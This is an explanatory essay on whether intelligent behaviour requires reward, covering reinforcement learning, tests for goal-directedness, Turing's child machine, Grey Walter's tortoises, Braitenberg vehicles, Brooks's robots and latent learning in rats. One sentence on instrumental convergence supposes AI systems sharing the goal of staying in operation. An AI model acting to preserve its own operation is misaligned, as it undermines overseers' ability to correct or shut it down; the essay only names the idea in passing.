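# Does intelligent behaviour need reward and punishment, or must it be wired in?

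## What counts as reward, wiring and a goal

An engineer can make a machine act purposefully by building the behaviour in or by building a program that learns it. A robot whose left light sensor is connected to its right wheel, and whose right sensor is connected to its left wheel, steers towards a lamp the first time someone switches the robot on. A program that learns to play a video game may start by pressing buttons at random, but it receives a number whenever the score changes, and over many games it comes to press the buttons that raised the score. This is called *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It is one of the main branches of artificial intelligence, and many of its methods began as ideas about how animals learn.

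Whether intelligent behaviour needs reward and punishment is three questions: whether a system needs reward to act intelligently, whether it needs reward to learn to act that way, and whether it needs reward to have goals. The answers can differ. The light-seeking robot acts without reward and never learns anything. A pupil can learn a poem by copying it out until she knows it, without anyone praising her. A program trained with millions of rewards may, once training stops, pursue an outcome that those rewards never measured, or no outcome at all.

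### Wiring and the signals that shape a system

*Wiring* is structure that fixes how a system responds before it has any experience. For example, people blink when dust touches the eye without having learned to. Evolution produced that reflex, and an engineer builds a similar response into an automatic door. Systems that learn also need wiring to fix what they can sense, what they can do and how experience changes them, so the difference between wired and learned is usually one of degree.

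A *reward signal* is a number that a learning system receives after acting, and that makes the preceding actions more likely if it is positive or less likely if it is negative. For example, the engineers of a music app that learns which song to play next might count +1 when the listener hears a song to the end and −1 when she skips it. The listener triggers the signal, but the engineers choose its value. A negative reward signal, such as this −1, is a *punishment*. For animals, the word keeps its ordinary sense of an unpleasant event that makes the preceding behaviour rarer. A cat that touches a hot stove feels pain, because evolution gave it nerves that make heat hurt, and it avoids the stove afterwards.

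Whoever sets the reward decides what it measures. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, called the choice arbitrary in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). In chess, the reward is for winning. For a squirrel, it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general, it is for avoiding pain and getting pleasure.

*Loss* is a number that measures how far a system's output is from a supplied correct answer, and training reduces it. Suppose a spam filter gives a message a 70 per cent chance of being junk, and a user has supplied the correct answer by marking it as junk. The filter is off by 30 points, and training adjusts it so that the next error of that kind is smaller. Loss and reward are easy to confuse because both are single numbers, but a correct answer shows in which direction the output was wrong. A reward only measures how good the chosen action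 was, so the system has to try other actions to find out whether they would earn more.

*Fitness* is how many offspring an organism or program leaves compared with its rivals. A rabbit with a thick coat in a cold valley may raise five young while its neighbours raise three. The rabbit receives no score, and it does not itself change. Winters, predators and the food supply determine which rabbits breed, and the population changes over generations. In a computer simulation, a programmer can select programs by scoring them and copying the best ones, or can let them all compete for space.

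Reinforcement learning looks further ahead than the next reward. The quantity it maximises is the *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, while γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts. Suppose a program in a maze loses 1 point for each ordinary step and gains 10 for stepping through the exit, which is three steps away. The rewards ahead are −1, −1 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. If a side door gives 5 points at once and ends the game, its return is 5, so walking to the exit is better. With γ = 0.5, the return from walking to the exit is −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, so the side door is better. The designer's choice of γ can therefore make the program patient or impatient in the same maze with the same rewards. A real program has no access to future rewards, so it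 has to estimate the return from what happened on earlier tries.

### A test for goals

A reward signal shapes a system from outside, but what the system then pursues is a separate question. A *goal* is an outcome that a system keeps bringing about by new means when something blocks the usual means. The psychologist William James described this in 1890 as "the fixed end, the varying means", in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever and never go round it, whereas Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water under an upturned jar stay lodged beneath the glass, while a frog in the same position searches until it finds a way down and round the rim.

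A thermostat fails this test. When the room cools, a switch closes and the boiler runs. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer, which looks like persistence but is only more of the same means. If someone disconnects the boiler, the switch stays closed, the room gets cold, and the electric heater in the corner stays off. Some heating systems have a backup heater that comes on when the main unit cannot cope. Such a system would pass for that one fault, because an engineer foresaw it. A fair test therefore needs several obstacles, including some that neither the designer nor the training provided for.

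A dog does better, and passes the test without our having to settle what it feels. Suppose it eats in the kitchen and gets there through the hall. If someone shuts the hall door, the dog may go round by the garden, scratch at the door, or pester someone to open it. If someone moves the bowl upstairs, the dog goes there once it smells the food, which suggests that it was seeking the meal rather than the kitchen itself.

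Failure is harder to read than success, because a system may fail for want of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to allow for that. The measure compares what an agent achieved with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − baseline) ÷ (full use − baseline)

The baseline is the performance of an agent that makes no use of its abilities. If random play earns 2 points, the agent's abilities would allow 10, and it earns 8, the result is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.75. A clumsy agent that does its best can still score 1. But the formula requires a task that somebody has specified, so it helps little in finding goals that nobody gave the system.

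Having a goal may also not be a fact about the system itself. Sutton's essay *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016) discusses the thermostat and, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, concludes that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues similarly that calling a system "goal-directed" indicates how well some formal model fits it, and cannot be considered an objective measure. One difficulty is that the same behaviour fits many goals. For example, a tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win in under an hour may play alike for most of a match.

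The blocked-route test answers part of this. An experimenter can set up a match in which the quick way to win differs from the safe way, and the two players will then play differently. But someone still has to choose the outcome and the obstacles, so a pass applies only to that outcome and those obstacles. This is a weaker result than "this system has goals", but much stronger than an impression.

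Goals also come in two kinds. When the dog heads for the garden door, getting into the garden is an *instrumental goal*, which the dog pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Eating is, as far as anyone can tell, a *final goal*, which the dog pursues for its own sake. An observer can tell them apart by supplying the suspected final goal directly, in this case by putting a full bowl on the dog's side of the door and seeing whether it still wants to go out. The distinction matters most for instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as staying in operation.

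### Why the definition of intelligence matters

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton accepts this definition, and told Patel that without goals a system is "just a behaving system". Intelligence requires goals under this definition, so nobody needs an experiment to find out whether it does.

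Reward comes in with a second premise, Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, according to which any goal can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, spell out what follows if both premises hold. Solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. It might also be necessary, since any system able to achieve all that people mean by goals would have to maximise reward "at least implicitly". (A related claim, that reward is enough, treats all the abilities of intelligence as serving reward maximisation.)

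The argument depends heavily on the word "implicitly". The light-seeking robot behaves much as if it were maximising brightness, so an observer can write down a reward that fits its behaviour, yet the robot never received a reward signal. The argument therefore shows at most that reward can describe every intelligent system, and leaves open whether reward had to produce the intelligence.

The reward hypothesis also has conditions. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can capture the ranking if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of rational choice, such as that the ranking has no cycles. The fifth requires that putting the same experience before two futures scales the gap in value between them by a fixed factor, which serves as γ in the return. *Three Dogmas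 of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes goals that break these rules. One axiom requires that every pair of outcomes be ranked, even if only as equally good. Someone who thinks happiness and justice cannot be compared cannot rank them, so a single number cannot express that person's goal. Bowling and colleagues distinguish more sharply than Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan between the agent's own goals and what its designer wants from it.

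 That distinction is worth keeping, because a reward can express what the designer wants while the trained system ends up pursuing something else.

Other definitions include reward. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled experts' informal definitions into a formal measure that scores an agent by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Reward is part of the grading here, so a wired agent could in principle earn a high score. Perdijk's master's thesis, *Artificial Reward and Punishment*, equates intelligence with adaptability and argues that reward and punishment, tied to keeping the body in a viable state, give experience its value. Perdijk calls an AI without them "alien", a claim about humanlike intelligence that leaves room for other kinds.

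Critics of Sutton separate goals from intelligence. One reader, commenting on the post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, says bacteria have goals without intelligence and language models have intelligence without goals. The reader adds that the goals in McCarthy's definition need not be the system's own, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the link between goals and intelligence, because a system could be very good at reaching whatever goal someone gives it and have none when left alone.

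There is no generally accepted definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six, including reward optimisation, complex problem solving, learning efficiency and prediction, and then proposes another, which combines predicting accurately with benefiting from the predictions. If intelligence means skill at reasoning and solving problems, however a system acquired it, the definition leaves open whether intelligence needs reward. To find out, we have to examine how systems with that skill acquired it.

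### Turing's child machine

In 1948, when electronic computers were still new, the British mathematician Alan Turing described in a report a machine that could be educated by reward and punishment. It followed a table that listed an action for each situation, with many entries initially blank. When the machine reached a blank, it chose an action at random and entered it provisionally. A "pain" signal from the operator erased the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent.

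In 1950 Turing made the idea part of a larger plan, which was to program something like a child's mind rather than an adult's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educate it. The machine would be built so that events shortly before a punishment signal were unlikely to recur, and events before a reward signal were more likely to. Turing said these definitions do not require the machine to have feelings. He expected the experimenter to try one child machine after another and keep the better designs. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

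Turing thought that reward and punishment could "at best be a part of the teaching process", because their number limits how much information they can give the pupil. His example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would end up "very sore indeed". A yes-or-no signal can at best halve the possibilities, so finding one word among 1,024 can take ten answers even with perfect questions, and a poem has hundreds of words. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels, above all a language in which the teacher could give orders. The machine would be built to carry out any order it had classed as well established. His plan combined wiring, reward and instruction. He reported that he had taught one such machine a few things, but by too unorthodox a method for the experiment to count as a real success.

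Four questions make it possible to compare a machine like this with a robot, a rat or a language model:

1. What did a designer or evolution wire in?
2. What signal changed the system?
3. What could the system then do?
4. When something blocked its usual route to an outcome, did it get there another way?

In Turing's 1948 machine, the wiring was the rule for filling, erasing and fixing entries, and the operator sent the pleasure and pain signals. Working on paper, Turing trained the machine to act as a general-purpose computer, using a technique he admitted was not much like teaching a child. He did not test it for a goal, so the fourth question can't be answered for this machine.

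## Robots wired to seek light

While Turing was working out on paper how to educate a machine, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter was building robots in Bristol that didn't need to be taught. He built the first two, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. Each had three wheels and a domed shell, and he called them tortoises.

Walter wanted to know whether rich behaviour requires a large brain or only a few richly connected parts. He reasoned that even two nerve cells, A and B, allow seven patterns of activity. Neither may be active, or only A, or only B, or both independently. A may drive B, B may drive A, or each may drive the other, which makes the creature alternate between two kinds of behaviour. He built his robot tortoises to test how much behaviour two cells could produce.

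### How the tortoises worked

Two valves, the glass tubes that amplified signals before transistors, took the place of nerve cells. Each valve operated a relay, an electrical switch, and the two relays set how much current reached two motors. One motor drove the single front wheel. The other turned the wheel and its upright column round and round in one direction. A photocell on the column received light only from the direction in which the wheel pointed. The shell hung on a rubber mount and closed a switch whenever something pushed it or a slope tilted it.

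Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), reprints the operating notes that Walter wrote for the tortoises in about 1960. They agree with the account in Walter's *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953), and together they give the circuit four states:

| Input | Driving motor | Steering motor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | Explores in loops |
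| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Approaches the light |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Touch or a steep slope | Half and full in turn | Full and half in turn | Pushes, turns and recoils |

In the dark, the robot crept forward while its front wheel kept turning, so it looped across the floor and its photocell scanned in every direction. When the photocell detected a lamp, the steering motor stopped, usually with the wheel at a slight angle, so the robot drove in a curve and eventually lost the light. The motor then restarted and turned the wheel until the photocell detected the lamp again, this time more nearly straight ahead. Each loss and recovery reduced the error. The robot's movement looked clumsy, but the circuit did not have to store the lamp's position.

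The light grew stronger as the robot approached, because brightness falls with the square of the distance. A lamp just bright enough to stop the steering at four feet is four times as bright at two feet. Close to the lamp, the signal was strong enough to work the first relay as well, which restarted the steering at half speed and turned the robot aside. Walter described this as seeking the best light rather than the most light. His photographs of the tortoises' paths show Elsie, one of the tortoises, circling a lamp, but Holland cautions that a robot that merely kept losing the beam could have left the same track.

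When the robot bumped into something, the shell switch fed the output of the second valve back into the first, and the pair stopped amplifying light and began to oscillate about once a second. The robot alternated between pushing hard while steering gently and steering hard while pushing gently, until the shell swung free. Even a bright lamp had no effect during this time. After contact ended, one more oscillation carried the robot clear before it could turn back towards the lamp and the obstacle.

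Walter was especially pleased with how the tortoise behaved between two equal lamps. In an old philosophical puzzle, a donkey halfway between two identical piles of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The tortoise's photocell could point only one way at a time, so the tortoise detected one lamp first and went to it. When that lamp became too bright, it wandered over to the other. *M. speculatrix*, a collection of Walter's remarks on this scanning mechanism, includes his comparison of the tortoise with a light-seeking "moth" built by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which had no scanner and would drive between two targets and miss both.

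He also designed the tortoises to recharge themselves. Their hutch contained a charger and a 20-watt lamp, which was bright enough to repel a tortoise with a full battery. As the battery ran down, the valves would amplify less, so the lamp would no longer repel the robot and it would drive in. Once the battery was charged, the lamp would repel the robot again. This would have given the robot something like hunger without any part that measured its need for power.

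However, the full cycle may never have worked. Holland found no record of it, and thinks someone had disabled the steering when a newsreel crew filmed Elsie heading home. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) adds that neither a restored tortoise nor the modern replicas have completed the cycle, perhaps because they needed finer adjustment. Walter wrote that most of his creatures, left alone, would "perish by the wayside". The photographs do show tortoises entering the hutch, but it is unclear whether a low battery sent them there.

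### Braitenberg's vehicles

Walter considered giving the robot two photocells. He wrote that it would then keep more closely to its beam, but someone would have to aim it roughly the right way, and it would no longer explore. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg started with two sensors for most of the machines in *Vehicles* (1984), his book of thought experiments.

His simplest two-sensor vehicles have a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each of two wheels. Each sensor's wire runs either to the wheel on its own side or across to the other. The wire can be exciting, so that more light speeds the wheel up, or inhibiting, so that more light slows it down. These choices give four vehicles, to which Braitenberg gave mock-psychological descriptions:

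| Wires | Effect of light | Behaviour | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed | Exciting | Turns away and speeds off | Coward |
| Crossed | Exciting | Turns towards the light and hits it at speed | Aggressive |
| Uncrossed | Inhibiting | Turns towards the light and stops, facing it | Loving |
| Crossed | Inhibiting | Lingers near the light, then turns away | Explorer |

The steering follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the light is on the left, so the left sensor reads 1.2 and the right sensor 1.0. Each unit of light adds 10 cm/s to the speed of the wheel it excites, and the wheels are 10 cm apart. The rate at which the robot turns left, in radians per second, is:

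turning rate = (right wheel speed − left wheel speed) ÷ distance between wheels

With crossed wires, the left sensor drives the right wheel at 12 cm/s and the right sensor drives the left wheel at 10 cm/s. The robot turns towards the light at (12 − 10) ÷ 10 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. Uncrossing the wires swaps the two speeds, so the robot turns away from the light at the same rate.

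A robot with crossed wires also corrects its own errors. As it turns left, the two readings become equal, and when both are 1.1 it drives straight ahead at 11 cm/s. If it turns too far, the right sensor receives more light and the robot turns back. A robot with uncrossed wires will also drive straight at the lamp if it is pointing exactly at it, but the slightest nudge to one side makes the readings unequal and turns the robot further away.

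In an inhibiting version, each wheel runs at 20 cm/s in the dark and slows by 10 cm/s for each unit of light. With uncrossed wires and the same readings, the left wheel runs at 8 cm/s and the right at 10 cm/s, so this robot also turns towards the lamp at 0.2 radians per second. It slows as it gets closer and stops where both sensors read 2.

An observer who saw only the turn could not tell this robot from the one with crossed, exciting wires. Braitenberg called the general point the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". As *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains, it is much harder to guess a mechanism from behaviour than to build one that produces it. Observers who cannot see the wires tend to attribute the behaviour to fear, aggression or love. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020), which presents a computer simulator for such vehicles, emphasises that much of the complexity comes from the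 body and the surroundings. The same wires produce a far more complicated path in a room with three lamps and a mirror than in a room with one lamp.

Walter's tortoises are real examples. If light, movable objects lay between a tortoise and a lamp, it pushed them aside on each trip, and after a while they sometimes stood neatly along the wall. Walter pointed out that this tidying came only from the reflexes for approaching light and escaping obstacles. Each tortoise also had a small headlamp that went out when its photocell detected light. In front of a mirror, the headlamp's reflection made the lamp switch off, which removed the reflection and let the lamp come back on, so the robot flickered and jigged. Walter was less cautious about this behaviour, writing in 1950 that a biologist who saw it in an animal would be justified in crediting the animal with self-recognition. But the circuit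 cannot distinguish the robot's own lamp from another robot's, and two tortoises that met face to face set off a similar dance.

A machine that reproduces an animal's behaviour shows that its mechanism is sufficient for that behaviour, but the animal may use a different one. Still, these robots are a reason to treat complicated movement as weak evidence of a complicated mind.

### Is feedback already purpose?

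Someone could accept every detail of the wiring and still say the robot has a purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had argued for this use of the word in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The idea came from Wiener and Bigelow's failed wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

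A robot with crossed wires relies on *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls what a system does next. When its two light readings differ, the robot turns until they match. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrasted machines that use negative feedback with one aimed at a luminous object in advance. That machine may hit its target, but no signal from the target alters its course on the way. They held that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, and they counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful regardless of what its builders intended.

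The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked this view in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that he seemed to object to nearly everything in the paper, including their criteria for telling purposeful from other behaviour. They gave the example of a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism was steering.

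On an open road, a human driver pursuing a man and a mechanism that only steers towards him might behave the same way. If the man went into a house, the driver could wait for him, get out and walk, or telephone him with a story to bring him outside, while the mechanism would drive into the wall. Feedback can keep it on course, but to pass the test for having a goal it would have to find other means of reaching the man. A thermostat also has negative feedback, and Walter put his tortoises' light-seeking in the same class.

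Braitenberg's simple vehicles mostly fail the test. They cope if someone moves the lamp or knocks them off course, because their sensors detect the change and the same rule corrects their course. But if someone puts a sheet of glass in front of the lamp, the aggressive vehicle will press against it for as long as its motors run. Corners trap these vehicles as well. In both cases, nothing in the wiring detects that the vehicle has stopped making progress.

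The tortoise does better because its shell switch starts a different behaviour. It can push a light obstacle aside, edge along a heavy one to its end, or turn round in a tight corner and set off another way. In one of Walter's photographs, Elsie disappeared behind a polished fire-screen on its way to a distant candle. It followed the candle's reflection on its own back for some time, then came out, detected the candle again and reached it.

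Walter did not need to foresee the fire-screen, because pushing and turning at random could get the tortoise past many shapes of obstacle. But he did foresee obstacles in general, and he built in the tortoise's one method for dealing with them. The tortoise could not plan a route that led away from the lamp before leading back to it, though it could stumble on one. Immovable furniture, a long search in the dark or a lamp on a high shelf could exhaust its battery, and people sometimes found a tortoise run down behind a couch. It had a goal in the narrow sense that it kept reaching moderate light despite obstacles it could bump into and wander round. Walter built in both the goal and the means of reaching it, without using reward.

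### Layers instead of a plan

Walter ranked the tortoise's reflexes so that obstacle avoidance always overrode light-seeking, and he noted that this interruption helped the robot eventually reach the lamp. In *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, Boden considers Walter's analysis equivalent to the "subsumption architecture" that the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1986. Brooks had read Walter's book as a child and built his own versions of the tortoise, according to LeBouthillier's *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* (1999).

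Most mobile robots before Brooks's took in sensor data, built a model of the room, planned a route through it and then carried out the plan. An error in the model carried through to the later steps, and a moved chair could make the plan useless. Brooks instead stacked complete behaviours, each with its own path from sensors to motors. In his robot Allen, the bottom layer kept the robot away from obstacles. A second layer made it wander by choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third looked for distant places and steered towards them. A higher layer could override signals in the layers below, but if it failed, the robot still avoided obstacles.

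His colleague Jonathan Connell used the same approach in Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that found cans drove the robot up to one and stopped. The part that controlled the arm monitored the wheels and began reaching when they stopped turning, without receiving any message from the part that found cans. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers. It would close at once on a can that a person put into it, because no plan required the earlier steps to come first.

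In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks concluded from such machines that intelligence needs no central model, and that a robot does better to "use the world as its own model" by sensing it again whenever it needs to know something. Evolution also took far longer to produce creatures that can move about and survive than to get from them to human reasoning, so he thought that moving and perceiving must be the hard part, and that reasoning might be fairly simple once they were in place.

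The main objection is that this approach works only for what the sensors can detect. The philosopher David Kirsh made this case in his reply, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). Much human activity depends on things that are absent. Someone who leaves home to buy milk is responding to a fridge they can no longer see and a shop they can't see yet, and sensing the street again won't tell them about either. Maja Matarić, who worked with Brooks, partly met this objection with Toto, a robot whose layers stored a map of the landmarks it had passed. But Toto succeeded by adding a model of the world, though the model was spread through the layers rather than held in a central store.

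The designer's work also grows quickly as behaviours are added, because any two might interfere with each other. With 10 behaviours there are 45 pairs to check, and with 100 there are 4,950. Brooks himself listed as an open question how many layers anyone could add before the interactions became too complex. His robots are good evidence that hand-built reflexes can produce robust movement in an ordinary office, but poor evidence about reasoning or language, where nobody managed to build the required layers by hand.

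### Learning by association

A designer can avoid some of this labour by letting the robot form its own connections, which does not have to involve reward. Walter built a circuit called CORA (Conditioned Reflex Analogue), modelled on the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. The dogs salivated at a sound that had regularly come before food. As Boden describes it, CORA received two stimuli in quick succession, and only the second naturally caused a response. After enough repetitions, the first caused the response by itself. The link faded unless the two stimuli occasionally came together again.

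Walter connected the circuit to a robot tortoise and set it the task of getting round a stool to reach its hutch. About a dozen times, he blew a police whistle and kicked the tortoise. He then took the stool away and blew the whistle, and the tortoise dodged as if it had hit something.

The kick followed the whistle whatever the tortoise was doing, and the circuit recorded only that the two occurred together. The kick therefore did not work as a punishment, though it looks like one. A flash of light after the whistle would have worked equally well, and would have taught the robot to approach at the sound.

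Walter then tried to teach the tortoise two lessons at once, with one note of the whistle meaning an obstacle and the other meaning food. Instead, the tortoise went to a dark part of the room and hovered there for about five minutes without responding to anything. He called this a sort of sulk and compared it to neurosis, another case of an observer seeing more in the behaviour than the wiring contains. The episode does show that two associations, each harmless alone, can disable a robot when they compete for the same motors.

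Braitenberg's later vehicles contain an imaginary wire called Mnemotrix, which conducts better each time the parts at its two ends are active together. *MAVRIC*, an account of a robot design based on his work, points out that a vehicle with this memory can behave in ways that nobody programmed into it. Suppose all the red lamps in a room are hot, and the vehicle's heat sensors already turn it away from heat. After several encounters, the connection between "red" and "hot" will be strong enough that the vehicle turns away from a red lamp while still at a distance, even if that lamp is cold.

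Braitenberg imagined a second wire, Ergotrix, for events that follow one another. It conducts in one direction, and it conducts better after the part at one end becomes active shortly after the part at the other. A vehicle with enough of it could begin to anticipate what comes next. In *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, Shalizi compares this to the philosopher David Hume's account of causation, in which people come to expect an effect because it has regularly followed its cause.

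These machines learn without reward, but only in a limited way. CORA could learn a new trigger for approaching or dodging, which Walter had already built in. It could not discover that another action, such as pushing the stool towards the hutch, would work better, because it never compared the results of different actions. A robot can use association to predict what is about to happen, but it needs some other mechanism to choose what to do about it.

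### Robots in 2026

The leading robots of 2026 run mostly on learned models. To teach a robot arm to fold a shirt, engineers typically record people operating the arm by remote control, then train a large neural network to predict the operator's next movement from the camera images and an instruction in words. The American company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data to train π0, released in 2024. The training signal is a loss, since the operator's movement supplies the correct answer. For walking, engineers more often use reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards for keeping the commanded speed and penalties for falling. Many robots combine both methods.

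Engineers still wire some robot behaviour by hand. Rañó describes wheeled robots that use Braitenberg's connections to reach a target, avoid obstacles, follow walls and track a smell to its source. The first Roomba vacuum cleaner, which Brooks's company iRobot began selling in 2002, covered a floor without a map by combining spirals, wall-following and turns after a bump. Even when a robot has a learned model, the model usually outputs only the position a joint should reach. A fixed feedback loop compares that position with the joint's actual one, often hundreds of times a second, and adjusts the motor. Engineers also wire the emergency stop separately, so that pressing it cuts power to the motors whatever the model outputs.

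## Learning without food or pain in maze rats and cultured neurons

Walter's CORA circuit could link a whistle to a kick, but it could not learn which of its own actions worked best. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike had studied that kind of learning in the 1890s by shutting hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. A cat clawed and pushed at everything until it happened to pull the loop that opened the door. Over repeated trials it wasted less time, and eventually it went straight for the loop.

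Thorndike generalised this in 1911 as the *law of effect*. When an action brings satisfaction, the connection between the situation and the action grows stronger, so the animal is more likely to repeat the action in that situation, while discomfort weakens the connection. He later gave up most of the claim about discomfort, because telling people "wrong" in his experiments had much less effect than telling them "right".

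Clark Hull and other behaviourists, who explained behaviour by stimuli and responses rather than thoughts, went further than this law. They held that an animal learns only when it makes a response and a *reinforcer*, such as food or relief from pain, follows. In *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a review of about four decades of maze experiments, Croake (1973) says this claim divided them from psychologists who thought animals could learn without reward. The claim can be tested because it implies that a rat that wanders through a maze without finding a reinforcer should learn nothing about it.

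### Rats that found no food

Hugh Blodgett ran the first important test in 1929 at Berkeley, in California. His maze had six forks, each with one arm that led onwards and one that was a dead end. Each hungry rat went through once a day. One group found food at the end every time, and its errors (entries into dead ends) fell steadily. A second group found an empty box for the first six days and ate only later, in the home cage. According to Croake, these rats made as many errors on the seventh day as on the first. They found food in the box at the end of the seventh day's run, and almost immediately they made as few errors as the rats that had found food all along. A third group, which first found food on day 3, also improved suddenly. Blodgett called this *latent learning*, because it did not show until the food arrived.

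His colleagues Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a maze of 14 forks and three groups of hungry rats. The first group found food at the end of the maze every day, the second never did, and the third did only from day 11. Rats reached the food only after finishing the run, so it could not have helped the third group on day 11. On day 12 that group's errors dropped sharply. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows the third group doing as well that day as the first. Ormrod (2008) notes that the third group went on to do better than the first, and that the second and third groups had both improved somewhat before day 11.

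The rats must have learned most of what they needed in the first ten days, because one meal could not have taught them the route. Fourteen forks with two arms each allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different sequences of first choices, and a meal at the end of a run carries no information about which turns were right. If the law of effect fully explained the rats' learning, the meal would have strengthened that day's wrong turns along with the correct ones. Turing saw the same shortage of information in teaching a child a poem by blows.

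Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout without food, and that the food then gave them a reason to use what they knew to avoid dead ends. He later called such knowledge a "cognitive map". *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) disputes the usual account that he was renouncing behaviourism by doing so.

### Looking for a hidden reward

Hull responded by changing his theory. In simplified form, the later version is:

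tendency to respond = habit × drive × incentive

Habit is the strength of the learned connection, drive is the strength of a need such as hunger, and incentive depends on how large a reward the animal has been getting. Habit grows with each rewarded trial, even if the reward is tiny. Suppose after ten days a rat's habit of taking the correct turns is 0.8 and its drive is 1, but its incentive is 0.1. Multiplying the three gives a tendency of 0.08, and the rat dawdles. Food raises the incentive to 1 and the tendency to 0.8, so the rat's performance improves overnight although its habit has hardly changed.

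Hull, too, came to separate learning from performance. But he still held that a habit forms only through some reward, so on his view Tolman's unfed rats must have been getting a reward that nobody had noticed.

The end of the run may have been a reward. The experimenter lifted the rat out of the last box and took it back to a cage where food came later, so the box could have become attractive. Buxton avoided this problem in 1940 by starting and ending rats' visits to a 12-fork maze at many different points. The rats explored for three nights and ate in their cages by day. He then put each hungry rat straight into the food box, let it have a few bites, and moved it to the start. The rats found their way to the food better than would be expected by chance or without the earlier exploration, although they had never run the maze for food.

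Another possible reward was relief at getting out of a dead end. MacCorquodale and Meehl rebuilt Blodgett's maze in 1951 and let rats explore it without food or water. After two days the rats already tended to avoid the dead ends, and the experimenters thought escaping them was the reinforcer. Such escapes could also explain why Tolman and Honzik's unfed groups improved a little.

Exploring might itself be the reward, which is much harder to rule out because a rat can't learn a maze without exploring it. Programmers have since given some game-playing programs a reward for novelty. Such a reward could explain why the rats kept moving and looking, but it would have strengthened turns into unfamiliar dead ends as much as turns along the correct path. To explain how the rats knew the route on day 12, we must also assume that they learned it by looking around, which was Tolman's point.

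A 1949 experiment by Tolman and Gleitman is harder for the behaviourists to explain, even though it used food. Rats learned a maze with one fork and a food box at the end of each arm, and ate equally often in both boxes. The experimenters then carried the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back. At the fork, 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the box where they had been shocked. Food had rewarded both turns equally, and the shock had not followed either turn, because the rats were outside the maze when they received it. The rats apparently combined two facts they had learned separately: which arm led to which box, and in which box they had been shocked.

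### How well the effect replicates

Croake sorts the experiments into four types, following an earlier review by Donald Thistlethwaite. His lists of positive and negative results come to:

| Type of experiment | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without food, then food at the end | 6 | 2 |
| Free exploration, then food or shock | 9 | 2 |
| Training with food and water while the rat wants neither | 6 | 2 |
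| Training under one need, testing under another | 6 | 11 |

Croake concludes that latent learning is real. His count deserves some caution because it includes as positive a 1946 study by Karn and Porter whose results, he says, were not statistically significant. He also explains most failures after the fact. For example, he suggests that Reynolds, and later Meehl and MacCorquodale, failed to reproduce Blodgett's result because they used dry food instead of Blodgett's wet mash. That may be right, but a reviewer can usually find a flaw in a failed experiment by looking for one. The free-exploration experiments are the best evidence, because they came closest to removing every reward from training and still mostly found latent learning. A 1965 experiment with 65 earthworms found none, so the ability may not extend to all animals that can learn.

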